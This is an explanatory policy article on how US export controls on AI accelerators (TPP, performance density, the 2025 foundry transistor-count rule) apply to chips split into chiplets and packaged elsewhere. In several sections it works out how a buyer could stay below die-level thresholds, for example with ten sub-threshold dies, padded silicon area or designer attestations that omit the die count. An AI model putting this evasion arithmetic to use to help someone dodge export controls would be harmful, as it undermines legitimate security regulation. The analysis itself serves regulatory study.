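# Dividing AI accelerators into small chiplets to stay below die-level thresholds

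## What are dies, chiplets and packages, and where can they be checked?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Buyers receive it as a package, a finished component that holds one or more pieces of silicon, called dies, and usually some memory, wired together. A chiplet is a die designed to work with others in the same package.

A foundry makes dies to other companies' designs, and often a different company, called a packaging house, mounts, connects and tests them. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on chips, has required a licence to send chips above certain performance levels to China. Since 2023 it has also given foundries a list of warning signs to look for in their orders. The split between foundries and packaging houses makes these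 controls harder to apply, because a foundry handles dies, while the performance that matters is often that of the package. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how a buyer could order a die with slightly fewer transistors than the number that would alert the foundry, then hire a packaging house to build it into a product over the performance limit.

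Most designers who divide an accelerator into several dies do so because large dies are hard to make, not to stay below die-level thresholds. A buyer who hides the dies' purpose from the foundry is a different case, but the two orders may look much the same to the foundry.

### From design file to server

An accelerator begins as a design file, which describes the circuit layer by layer. The designer holds this file and knows everything a regulator would want to know, including how many dies will go into each package and how fast the accelerator should run. Many designers own no factories. Nvidia, the best-known seller of accelerators, hires outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

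The foundry needs the circuit's layout to make masks, the plates that carry the pattern. BIS saw two obstacles to working out the product's purpose from the same file: contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential design, and performance is hard to judge from a design file even when the contract allows the analysis.

The foundry then projects the pattern onto a disc of silicon, the wafer, and etches and deposits material in many rounds until the wafer carries rows of copies of the die. At this point the foundry knows the die's area, because it prints the die, and the node, which is the generation of manufacturing process (such as 7 nm or 5 nm) and determines how densely the transistors are packed. BIS called the node "immediately verifiable by the foundry". Multiplying the area by the node's density gives a rough transistor count for the die. The foundry can't tell from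 the wafer what will later be placed next to that die.

The foundry also knows the shape of the transistors, which US rules use to identify advanced chips. A transistor is a switch in which an electrode, the gate, controls whether current flows along a channel. In older, planar transistors, the channel lies flat in the silicon and the gate covers it from above. As transistors shrank, a gate on one side no longer shut off the current well enough, so manufacturers raised the channel into a thin fin with the gate on three sides (a FinFET). More recently, they have run the channel through stacked sheets that the gate surrounds completely (gate-all-around). SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* places the first gate-all-around processes at 3 nm and 2 nm. Both designs are non-planar, and practically every die that does the computing in a current accelerator uses one of them.

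Testing starts before the wafer is cut. Intel's *Semiconductor Chip Packaging* describes the testing sequence that the company sells to outside customers. In wafer sort, a machine touches probes to each die on the wafer and runs electrical tests. After cutting, the dies are tested again in die sort, so that only working ones go on to assembly. Whoever runs these tests learns which dies work and something about their electrical behaviour, even if someone else wrote the tests. Intel, for example, also offers to run a customer's own test programs on the customer's own test hardware.

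The dies then go to the packaging house, along with the memory, which for Nvidia comes from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the computing dies and feed them data quickly. To do its job, the packaging house needs to know how many dies go into each package and whether HBM goes in with them. It depends on the foundry or the customer to tell it the node. BIS therefore treats the transistor count of a whole package as something the foundry and the packaging house can verify only by talking to each other.

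The foundry and the packaging company may be the same. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes wafers for Nvidia, also runs its own plants for assembling and testing packages. A foundry that does both sees the whole product. But the dies in one package may also come from several foundries, each with records of only part of the product. AnandTech's *3DFabric* gives the example of a graphics processor whose main die, memory and underlying silicon all come from different makers. Mark Gardner, in *Intel Foundry's Advanced Packaging Innovations Lead the Industry*, advertises Intel's ability to "mix and match dies from various foundries".

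Performance can first be measured when the package is complete. Before then, the only figures available are the designer's own or estimates based on die area and process node. In Intel's sequence, the completed package goes through burn-in, which stresses it at high temperature to expose weak parts, then a final electrical test, and then a system-level test that imitates real use.

Contract manufacturers do the final assembly and testing. Nvidia names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that do this for its products, which it typically delivers as modules or whole racks of servers. A firm that holds a working server can read the model number and run a benchmark. The US government already requires checks on some accelerators at this stage. A Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rule from January makes independent testing in the United States a condition for certain exports to China,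 and Nvidia reports that its licence for H200 accelerators requires an inspection there before shipment. These tests measure the right thing, but they apply only when an exporter has asked for a licence, a step that a buyer with something to hide would avoid.

### Why designers divide accelerators

A lithography tool, the machine that projects the chip's pattern onto the wafer, can expose at one time an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Both Chip Scale Review (2022) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* give this figure. Engineers call it the reticle limit, after another word for the mask that carries the pattern. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?* attributes the limit to the standard mask size, six inches square, and to the tool shrinking the pattern fourfold on its way to the wafer. In practice, a designer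 who wants more silicon than this in one product has to use more than one die.

The limit will soon be tighter for some products. The newest lithography tools, known as high-NA, shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction, which halves the field to roughly 429 square millimetres. Manufacturers can stitch two exposures together to make a larger die, but the joins may lower yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Bigger masks would restore the old field but require new equipment throughout the mask industry, and Semiconductor Engineering found manufacturers sceptical about the cost.

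Smaller dies have higher yield, even well below the limit. A defect can ruin the whole die it lands on, so it wastes less silicon when dies are small. *Chiplet-Gym* (Mishty and Sadi, 2024) models this for accelerators and finds that as dies grow, yield falls and the cost per working square millimetre rises. Packaging several dies together also costs money, so using smaller dies does not always save money overall.

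Some parts of a processor gain little from an advanced node. Input-output circuits, which carry signals on and off the chip, hardly shrink when transistors do. Beica (2026), in *Heterogeneous Integration*, recommends making them on older, cheaper processes and keeping the leading node for the computing dies. Beica works for the chipmaker Rapidus, which has an interest in the approach, but TSMC was giving its customers the same advice in 2020. One package can therefore combine dies from several nodes. Intel's Data Center GPU Max contains 47 active dies from five nodes, with more than 100 billion transistors in total.

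These reasons are unrelated to export rules. A limit on the individual die can therefore become less effective over time even if no one tries to evade it, because ordinary engineering is moving computing power from single large dies to groups of smaller ones.

### How the dies become one processor

Separate dies work well as one processor only if data moves between them quickly. The wiring and circuits that carry this data are called die-to-die links, and they need finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board provides. The usual solution is an interposer, a thin layer under the dies that connects them with very fine wiring. In TSMC's *CoWoS*, the packaging technology that Nvidia uses, computing dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on a shared interposer, which rests on the package's base. Most interposers are passive, meaning they contain wiring but no logic. An active interposer also has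 working circuits, so it is another die to consider when counting the package's transistors.

Intel instead embeds small silicon bridges in the base of the package, only where two dies meet. Gardner argues that this wastes less silicon than a full interposer in large packages. Engineers call both arrangements 2.5D because the dies lie side by side.

In 3D stacking, one die sits on top of another. Tiny copper bumps, or copper pads bonded directly to each other, join the two dies, and vertical wires through the silicon carry power and signals to the package below. Stacking shortens the distance data travels. It also fits two dies into the footprint of one, so a package's outline is a poor guide to how much silicon it contains.

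These methods have allowed packages to grow far beyond the reticle limit. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC now mass-produces interposers 5.5 times the reticle size, or about 4,700 square millimetres, and plans to reach 14 times in 2028. Gardner gives similar figures for Intel, of more than eight times the reticle size in 2026 and more than twelve times by 2028. No single die in any of these products would exceed 858 square millimetres, so a rule that screens dies individually would never apply to a larger area.

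### Why controls start at the foundry

Foundries are an attractive place to put a control because there are so few of them, although a foundry can learn little about the finished product. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) mentions only TSMC, Samsung and Intel in its account of the 2 nm generation, and describes TSMC as dominant at the leading edge and the other two as challengers. TrendForce put TSMC's share of all foundry revenue, including older nodes, at 70.4% in the last quarter of 2025, with Samsung second at 7.1%.

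There are many more chip designers and packaging houses than capable foundries. When BIS published its first lists of trusted companies in January 2025, it named 24 packaging houses and 33 chip designers, and these were only the firms it had already approved. BIS said it made foundries report on their customers because the few capable foundries could help verify the much larger number of designers and packaging houses they work with. A die also has to pass through a foundry before it can go anywhere else, and a shell company cannot build a leading-edge factory to avoid the check. But a US rule depends on the US government being able to compel the foundry, which is a weaker assumption for Chinese manufacturers than for TSMC.

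### Thresholds on the die and on the package

A die-level threshold applies a limit to each die separately, while a package-level threshold applies it to the sum of the relevant dies in the finished package. Suppose the limit is 30 units of computing power, and a designer builds an accelerator from four dies of 20 units each. Each die is below a die-level threshold, but the accelerator totals 80 units and exceeds a package-level threshold. A single die with all 80 units would exceed both.

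The foundry cannot tell from the wafers how many dies will go into each product. If a customer ordered 40,000 of these dies, the wafers would be identical whether the dies were meant for 40,000 permitted products of 20 units each or 10,000 accelerators of 80 units each. A close study of the layout might reveal circuits for die-to-die links along the edges of the die, but many harmless chiplets have those too.

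Lowering the die-level limit does not make the die-level test work. With a limit of 15 units, the foundry would stop the four-die accelerator, but also every product that contains a single 20-unit die. The designer could then switch to six dies of 14 units each, which would pass the new test and total 84 units. To apply the package-level threshold instead, the foundry would need to know how many dies go into each package, which it cannot learn from its own production line. The packaging house is the first company other than the designer to know that number.

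## Does dividing a chip lower its score under the US performance thresholds?

Dividing an accelerator into chiplets lowers the total processing performance (TPP) of each die but not of the finished package. US export rules use both TPP, which measures computing power, and performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of silicon. When a designer cuts a chip into equal parts, the TPP of each part falls with its size, while the density stays the same. A small enough part passes the US test on its own, however powerful the finished accelerator is.

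### Why BIS replaced bandwidth with density

The controls of October 2022 added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods that may need an export licence. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original test as requiring both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data rate to and from other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The data rate covered all inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory, according to Hackaday's *Chinese Chips Are Being Artificially Slowed to Dodge US Export Regulations* (2022). It mattered because developers train large models on many chips that have to keep exchanging results.

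Since the entry applied only to chips that met both conditions, a designer could avoid it by slowing the links without reducing computing power. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon as basically identical to the originals, with less bandwidth and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. The slower links turned out to be a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and reorganised the computation to make up for the lost bandwidth.

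BIS came to a similar view of such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips below the old limits could train AI models nearly as well as those above them. The new test therefore has no bandwidth condition. (One reply to a public comment in the same document says that BIS kept it, but the revised entry contains no such limit.)

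Dropping bandwidth made the test simpler but made it harder to decide which weaker chips to include. Bill Drexel of the think tank CNAS discusses a test of computing power alone in its *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse*. Such a test would have to include less powerful chips and might cover graphics processors for video games. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600 because a buyer could train large models on a greater number of weaker chips. A limit of 1,600 alone would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips.

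BIS added performance density to tell new chips from old ones, since newer designs and processes fit more computing into each square millimetre. It also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

### The formulas and cut-offs

The current definitions are:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added over all processing units on the integrated circuit

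Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If the two multiplied numbers differ in bit length, the formula uses the longer one. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value the formula gives. The formula uses the chip's speed on dense data, not the higher speed that manufacturers often advertise for sparse data, where the chip can skip many zeros.

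In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a designer can't lower the score by quoting the speed at a different precision.

The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of all logic dies made on a process with non-planar transistors. According to CSET, a BIS official clarified in November 2023 that caches, the small memories built into a logic die, count towards this area, but separate stacks of HBM do not.

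Entry 3A090 has two paragraphs for processors, each with two alternative tests:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

Data-centre chips in 3A090.a need an ordinary licence for export to China. For those in 3A090.b, an exporter can use a lighter procedure, notifying BIS in advance and waiting 25 days for a possible objection.

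These numbers date from October 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated them when it last reissued the entry in February 2025. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the numbers and changed only how officials judge licence applications. Products with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200, can now get case-by-case review for China instead of a presumption of denial. The rules therefore include bandwidth again, but this time it is memory bandwidth, and it affects the chance of getting a licence rather than whether one is needed.

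### The H100 in ten parts

Nvidia's H100 has one logic die of about 814 square millimetres and a TPP of about 15,800, which corresponds to 1,975 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. IFP, a US think tank, says the H100 and the H200, which share the same logic die, have almost ten times the threshold TPP. This is consistent with 15,800 if IFP means the 1,600 threshold.

Suppose a designer could cut this die into equal parts without losing any performance or adding any area. The result for one part, classified alone as a data-centre chip, would depend on the number of parts:

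| Number of parts | TPP of each | Area of each (mm²) | Performance density | Paragraph that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| 4 | 3,950 | 204 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| 9 | 1,756 | 90 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| 10 | 1,580 | 81 | 19.4 | none |

Four parts would have been enough under the 2022 test, because each would score below 4,800. The 2023 test still covers the four parts, since their density is more than three times the cut-off of 5.92. Real chiplets would also need area for die-to-die links, which would lower the density a little but leave it far above 5.92. With ten parts, the TPP of each falls below 1,600 and the density no longer matters.

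The margin at ten parts is only 20 points, and CSET notes that a single die may have a higher TPP than the package it goes into, because manufacturers often disable some of its circuits during testing and packaging. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the H100's die, for example, has 18,432 of Nvidia's basic computing cores, but the fastest version on sale has 16,896 switched on, which allows Nvidia to sell dies with a few defects. If TPP rises in proportion to the number of cores, the complete die would score about 17,200, and a tenth of it about 1,720, which is over the limit. The designer would then need eleven parts, or would have to leave some of the computing circuits out of the design.

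When a package contains several dies, each die scores less than the whole package. If an H100 were divided into ten dies that each score 1,580, a package containing all ten would still score 15,800. Its total die area would still be 814 square millimetres and its performance density 19.4, and it would fall under 3A090.a as the original H100 does.

### Which parts count together

The TPP formula counts the chiplets in a package together, because it adds up all the processing units "on the integrated circuit". CSET reads the rule more broadly, saying that exporters should calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board, because US export regulations define an integrated circuit so broadly that the term can include several packages bonded to a common board. On this reading, a manufacturer gains nothing by putting the ten parts in ten separate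 packages if it then mounts them all on one board. CSET says the rules have treated chiplets and multi-chip boards this way since October 2022.

The case for adding up the performance of the dies in a package is stronger than the case for adding up the performance of the packages on a board. In a 2023 reply to a question about overlapping entries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that 3A090 controls items by "the performance of a single chip". That is hard to reconcile with a sum over a whole board unless "chip" has the same broad meaning as "integrated circuit". The package raises no such doubt, because when BIS warned in January 2025 about dies that buyers later package into products above the thresholds, it assumed that the packaged product has its own score.

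Even on CSET's reading, scores are added only for chips on the same board. If a buyer puts one 1,580-point part on each of ten boards and networks the boards together, each board still scores 1,580. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers and assemblies that contain a 3A090 chip, but it would not apply here because none of the boards would contain one. An older entry for computers, 4A003, does combine the performance of several chips, though with a different formula and for a different purpose.

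A designer with ordinary engineering reasons for using chiplets therefore gets no advantage from these rules, because it has to classify the finished accelerator, whose score includes every die. For someone hiding the purpose of the dies, the relevant score is that of each die when the foundry ships it, because the dies are still separate items at that point. But CSET points out that a company is liable if it knows that a violation is likely to happen later, so a foundry that knew ten dies would go into each package could not rely on the score of one.

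### Does performance density stop buyers from combining small chips?

In its 2023 rule, BIS said the performance density limit prevents buyers from getting around the controls by purchasing a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that together would equal a restricted one.

The claim holds for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800. Without the density limit, a buyer could match an H100 with four modern chips of 3,950 each. With the limit, all four need a licence, and the buyer would need ten chips of 1,580 to avoid one. Matching Nvidia's B300 would take about 35 of these smaller chips, since Del Sozzo and colleagues put its TPP at 3.54 times that of the H200, or about 56,000. More chips require more links and packaging work, so the density limit makes the workaround harder even where it doesn't forbid it.

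The density limit has no effect on chips with a TPP below 1,600, because every test that uses density also requires a TPP of at least 1,600. For modern chips, the limit is therefore a lower TPP threshold, and BIS's claim is too broad as written. BIS could remove this minimum, but a small chip can be as dense as a large one, so the entry might then cover small, efficient chips with very little total computing power.

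The exemption for chips outside data centres leaves a wider gap. A quarter of an H100, with a score of 3,950, would fall outside 3A090 if it was not designed or marketed for data centres. CSET expects officials to look at technical features, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and at public material such as datasheets. Both are easier to check on a finished product than on a bare die that no one has advertised. A buyer willing to lie could say the dies were for gaming, and would need only four to match an H100's score. This has been harder to do at a foundry since 2025, because foundries must now start by presuming that many advanced dies are for data centres.

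### How extra silicon changes the density

A designer can also lower a chip's performance density by adding die area. *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025) notes that engineers normally try to get the most performance from the least power and die area. The density limit instead gives them a reason to make a chip larger than it needs to be.

Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for export under the US rules, and its die is large for its computing power. The H20's TPP is about 2,370, or 15% of the H200's, calculated from the gaps that Del Sozzo and colleagues report between the B300 and those two models. The H20 uses the same 814 square millimetre die as the H200, with much of the computing power disabled, so its performance density is about 2.9. Both scores are just under the cut-offs of 2,400 and 3.2, so the H20 falls under neither paragraph.

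At a TPP of 2,400 or more, a data-centre chip stays outside both paragraphs only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. A single die can't reach that area because the reticle limit is 858 square millimetres, but several dies in one package can. A package with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of non-planar logic, or at least four dies, and TSMC already mass-produces interposers with room for more than that. Chiplets can therefore roughly double the TPP of a product that stays outside the entry, even when the exporter honestly counts the whole package.

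Adding dies to lower performance density would make the package poor value for most buyers, because it would hold more than three and a half times as much logic silicon as an H100 and have less than a third of its TPP. The designer could save money by making the extra dies on an older process, since the first FinFET generations, at around 16 nm, also count as non-planar. Large caches would count as well, and could be useful. The method stops working at a TPP of 4,800, because 3A090.a then applies at any density.

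The applicable die area excludes dies made with planar transistors, so moving input-output circuits to an old enough node raises the density score. For example, an accelerator might have a TPP of 2,000, computing dies totalling 400 square millimetres and a separate input-output die of 300. If the input-output die has FinFETs, the applicable area is 700 square millimetres and the density is 2.9, so neither paragraph applies. If the same die is made on an old planar process, only the 400 square millimetres count, so the density is 5.0 and the accelerator falls under 3A090.b.

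The exclusion prevents designers from lowering performance density by adding the cheapest silicon. It also means that two accelerators with the same computing power and total area can have different performance densities.

### How much performance can a compliant design recover?

A designer who stays within the thresholds still has many choices. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) identified which chip features the US rules limit, then searched through compliant designs. They judged each design by how well it runs large language models and compared the best ones with a baseline device that the export controls restrict.

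The optimised designs were 4% faster at prefill, when the model processes the user's prompt, and 27% faster at decoding, when it produces the answer piece by piece. This difference fits how the two tasks use hardware. Prefill depends mostly on computing power, which TPP limits directly. Decoding depends more on how quickly memory can deliver data, which neither TPP nor density measures.

Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well different measures predict a chip's actual performance. Chips with the same theoretical computing power can perform very differently on a given task. When they added limits on specific architectural features to the existing measures, the spread of results was up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical computing power alone. They argue that regulators could use such features to define gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI, instead of relying on how a company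 markets its product, as they currently do.

The study is only indirectly relevant to chiplets. It concerns compliant devices, and its gains of 4% and 27% come from better design within the limits. Neither figure isolates the effect of dividing a device into several dies or applies to a buyer who assembles ten compliant dies into a package that no longer complies. That buyer would be aiming for an H100's full TPP of 15,800, nearly seven times that of an H20, minus whatever performance is lost by dividing the chip.

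## How does the US foundry rule treat a die that will be packaged elsewhere?

Since January 2025, a foundry subject to US export rules has had to presume that almost any modern logic die it ships is a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry can rebut the presumption with a transistor count, but the count must include every advanced logic die in the finished package. A die that would not need a licence on its own can therefore need one because of the other dies packaged with it. The foundry can also rely on a statement from a trusted designer, which requires no count.

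### The warning sign of 2023

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave foundries a warning sign, Red Flag 19, that applied when the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The foundry had to take this warning seriously whatever performance figures the customer supplied.

A foundry that meets a red flag has to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, but the red flag does not itself ban the transaction. If the answers leave doubts, the foundry should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

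Red Flag 19 described a finished product, but foundries often ship bare dies. BIS described the resulting gap in January 2025. A packaging house could build a die with just under 50 billion transistors into a product above the performance thresholds. The foundry would see a die below the limit and no HBM, so it would have no reason to ask questions.

BIS also concluded that the figure of 50 billion transistors was too high. Some chips below that figure can exceed the performance thresholds on their own, and the flag gave foundries no guidance on those chips. BIS considered the danger real because it had seen persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

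### The presumption and how to rebut it

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. Under Red Flag 19, a foundry could ship unless something about the order looked suspicious. Now it must presume that the die falls under 3A090.a, the stricter paragraph for processors, and is meant for data centres. The presumption covers any logic die made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, so a phone processor starts with the same presumption as an accelerator. It binds foundries and packaging houses, but not the companies that later buy or resell the chips.

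The customer's word alone no longer counts as evidence, because the customer may be a shell company. Note 1 to the entry, which the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted in February 2025, gives foundries and packaging houses three ways to rebut the presumption.

An "approved" or "authorised" designer can vouch for the chip by supplying a datasheet or another statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, showing that it is outside 3A090.a. Approved designers are companies that US agencies have vetted individually, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla. Authorised designers have not been vetted this way, but they must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country that BIS regards as a partner in export control. They must also have no location or ultimate parent company in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. They have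 to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passes on to BIS every quarter.

Alternatively, the foundry can package the dies itself, at a plant outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attest that the finished package is below a transistor limit. BIS accepts this because a foundry that does its own packaging knows what goes into the product without relying on the customer.

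An approved packaging company can make the same attestation. BIS built its initial list from companies already handling advanced logic, then vetted each one with the other export control agencies.

The limit for both kinds of packager is 30 billion transistors, with higher figures in later years for packages that contain no HBM:

| Year of shipment | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
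| 2025 and 2026 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion |
| 2027 | below 30 billion | below 35 billion |
| 2028 | below 30 billion | no higher figure given |
| 2029 onwards | below 30 billion | below 40 billion |

If none of the three kinds of evidence is available, the foundry must follow the licence rules for 3A090.a, but it may still be able to ship the die. A designer whose accelerators really are controlled has no reason to rebut the presumption, and for such cases BIS has a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. It lets foundries send controlled dies to private companies for development, production or storage, provided that the dies come from an approved or authorised designer and that the recipient is neither located nor headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Under these conditions, a chiplet designer can declare that its product is controlled and still have the dies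 sent to a packaging plant.

### How the transistor count works

The count that matters is the *aggregated approximated transistor count*, which takes two steps:

Approximated transistor count of one die = transistor density of the node × area of the die

Aggregated approximated transistor count = the sum of these figures for all advanced logic dies in the package

The density is the maximum number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, not the number the designer put there. Real dies are usually less dense, so the estimate may be well above the true count. If the estimate is below the limit, the die is too, but a die can also be below the limit when its estimate is above it.

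For close cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security allows a second method. The foundry or packaging house can estimate the number of transistors by running standard design-verification software on the GDS file, which holds the die's layout. The foundry may need the customer's permission if its contract forbids it to analyse that file.

Suppose a node fits 120 million transistors into a square millimetre, and a customer orders computing dies of 150 square millimetres. The customer plans to package four of them with an input-output die from an older process and several stacks of HBM.

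| Part of the package | Calculation | Transistors counted |
|---|---|---|
| One computing die | 120 million × 150 | 18 billion |
| All four computing dies | 4 × 18 billion | 72 billion |
| Input-output die, 28 nm, planar | not advanced logic | 0 |
| HBM stacks | memory, not logic | 0 |
| Whole package | | 72 billion |

A foundry applying the old threshold of 50 billion transistors to the die would have counted 18 billion and shipped it. Under the 2025 rule, no packager could truthfully attest that this package has fewer than 30 billion, so the presumption stands. If the customer instead puts one computing die in each package, the count is 18 billion, and the packager can overcome the presumption by attesting to it.

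The design file would help a customer with a single 270-square-millimetre die on the same node. Density times area gives 32.4 billion transistors, which is over the limit. If the software counts 25 billion in the layout, the packager can use that figure and the die passes.

### What the count leaves out

Memory, logic made on older planar processes, and passive interposers add nothing to the count. HBM matters only because a package that contains it does not qualify for the higher limits that start in 2027. Each package is counted separately, even when several are on the same board.

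More importantly, a transistor count doesn't measure computing power. A transistor in a cache counts as much as one in an arithmetic circuit, and clock speed doesn't affect the count. On the invented node, a package with just under 30 billion transistors would hold 250 square millimetres of logic. If that logic had the same computing power per square millimetre as Nvidia's H100, the package would have a TPP of about 4,850, enough to put it in 3A090.a.

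Such a package would still need whatever licence its actual performance requires, because the attestation removes only the presumption. But the foundry would no longer have its main reason to look more closely. BIS says that a package below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That may be true of products on the market, most of which are much larger, but the arithmetic allows an advanced chip below the limit. A buyer could exploit this with one medium-sized die per package, without using chiplets.

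### How much depends on trust

None of the three routes requires anyone outside the supply chain to open a package or run a benchmark. The foundry relies on its own packaging line or on a statement from another company, and BIS relies on its vetting of those companies, in which it looks at their compliance record, ownership, location and trading history. Approved companies must keep records and report material changes, and BIS can suspend or revoke their status.

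There is good reason for this trust in the case of a packaging house, which places the dies itself and can hardly be mistaken about how many go into each package. To give a false number, it would have to lie and risk its listing for one customer. The rule is looser about where the packaging happens. A foundry that packages its own dies must do so outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but Note 1 contains no such condition for approved packaging houses.

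The designer route is weaker for chiplets because it doesn't require anyone to state how many dies the package will contain. Note 1 refers to the "final packaged IC" each time it deals with packagers, but only to "the IC" when it deals with designers. A designer ordering a die equal to one-tenth of an H100 could truthfully report a TPP below the 1,600 minimum without mentioning the nine other dies that will be packaged with it. BIS clearly wants to control the finished product, and a designer who knowingly hid the plan could still be liable for the later violation. But the foundry would have a datasheet that looks correct, and the route doesn't require it to ask about the other dies.

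This matters little for approved designers such as Nvidia, which BIS knows well. Authorised designers are a larger group that BIS knows less well. It accepts them because it thinks companies in partner countries are less likely to misstate their chips' specifications, and that their governments share the US interest in preventing diversion. BIS also wanted most trade to continue without a licence, and designers in these countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. It expected the whole rule to produce only 375 additional licence applications a year.

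The safeguard for authorised designers is a vetting form. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has foundries check whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it appears on the US government's list of restricted parties, and whether anything about the transaction is odd, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a party that seems to be paying too much. Any concern that the foundry can't resolve counts as a red flag. The quarterly report also lists the designer's name, the products and the quantities sold. BIS's summary of the report does not mention the number of dies in each package, although the foundry could ask for it on the vetting form.

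A well-designed front company would try to look normal on these points. It could have a real office in a partner country, pay market prices, and hide its Chinese owner behind several other firms. The form makes such a scheme harder and creates records that investigators can use, but it covers only the customer's account of itself and doesn't involve testing the product.

### Drafting errors

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to give foundries "objective, bright-line rules", but parts of Note 1 are hard to follow. BIS reissued the entry in February 2025 to correct its licence table, where the row for the worldwide licence requirement had covered everything except 3A090.a, the one paragraph BIS meant it to cover.

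The correction did not fix a stranger mistake in the last paragraph of Note 1, which sets out when foundries must presume that a die is controlled. Read literally, the paragraph applies the presumption to dies going into packages *below* 30 billion transistors, which the preceding paragraphs clear. BIS's January explanation of the rule has "exceeding" here, which makes sense and is surely what the agency intended.

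The limits for packages without HBM also omit 2028. Note 1 gives 35 billion for shipments "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for 2029 or later, so on a literal reading the limit falls back to 30 billion in 2028. BIS may have meant the 2027 figure to last two years, but a cautious foundry would use 30 billion.

The note also has smaller errors about designers. One paragraph gives the wrong location in the regulations for the list of approved designers. Another mentions only approved designers when describing who can attest to performance, although the note earlier gives authorised designers the same right. A foundry with good lawyers can work out what all these passages mean from the rest of the text. The uncertainty about what "the IC" means for a chiplet is more serious, because the surrounding text does not resolve it.

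### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, asked for changes to the foundry rule in March 2025. *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025) did not dispute that export controls are necessary, but argued that the rule catches harmless products and requires statements that companies cannot properly make. BIS had published its reasons for the rule two months earlier, and they answer some of these objections better than others.

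One complaint is about timing. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the packaging house's attestation before it can ship the dies there. The "final packaged IC" does not exist yet, so the packaging house can describe only the planned package, and even for that it needs technical details from the foundry. SIA therefore wanted BIS to let foundries ship to approved packaging houses without an attestation.

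SIA is right that the attestation is a forecast, but the plan already includes the key figure, the number of dies in each package, and BIS expected the two companies to check the transistor count together. SIA's proposal would delay the check until the packaging house, which faces the same presumption, ships the finished product. By then, the dies would already have left the foundry.

The association also asked BIS to exclude dummy transistors, which do no computing. Designers add them so that etching and polishing affect the whole wafer evenly, which raises yield. SIA said that Note 1 gave no guidance on them, although the design-file method covers "both active and passive" transistors, and "passive" could well include dummies. The dispute matters only for that method, because an estimate from density and area is the same whatever the designer puts on the die. Excluding dummies would make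 the design-file count a better guide to computing power, but someone would have to decide which transistors are idle, and BIS had chosen transistor counts because companies can verify them.

SIA's request with the largest consequences for chiplets was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It argued that such chips are far below the level that worries BIS and are unlikely to train AI models. This is reasonable for a product with one die. On the invented node, 10 billion transistors occupy about 83 square millimetres, and even at the H100's performance density such a die would score only about 1,600. But if foundries applied the threshold to each die, a customer could order ten dies of 9 billion transistors for every package, and the foundry would not have to ask about any of them.

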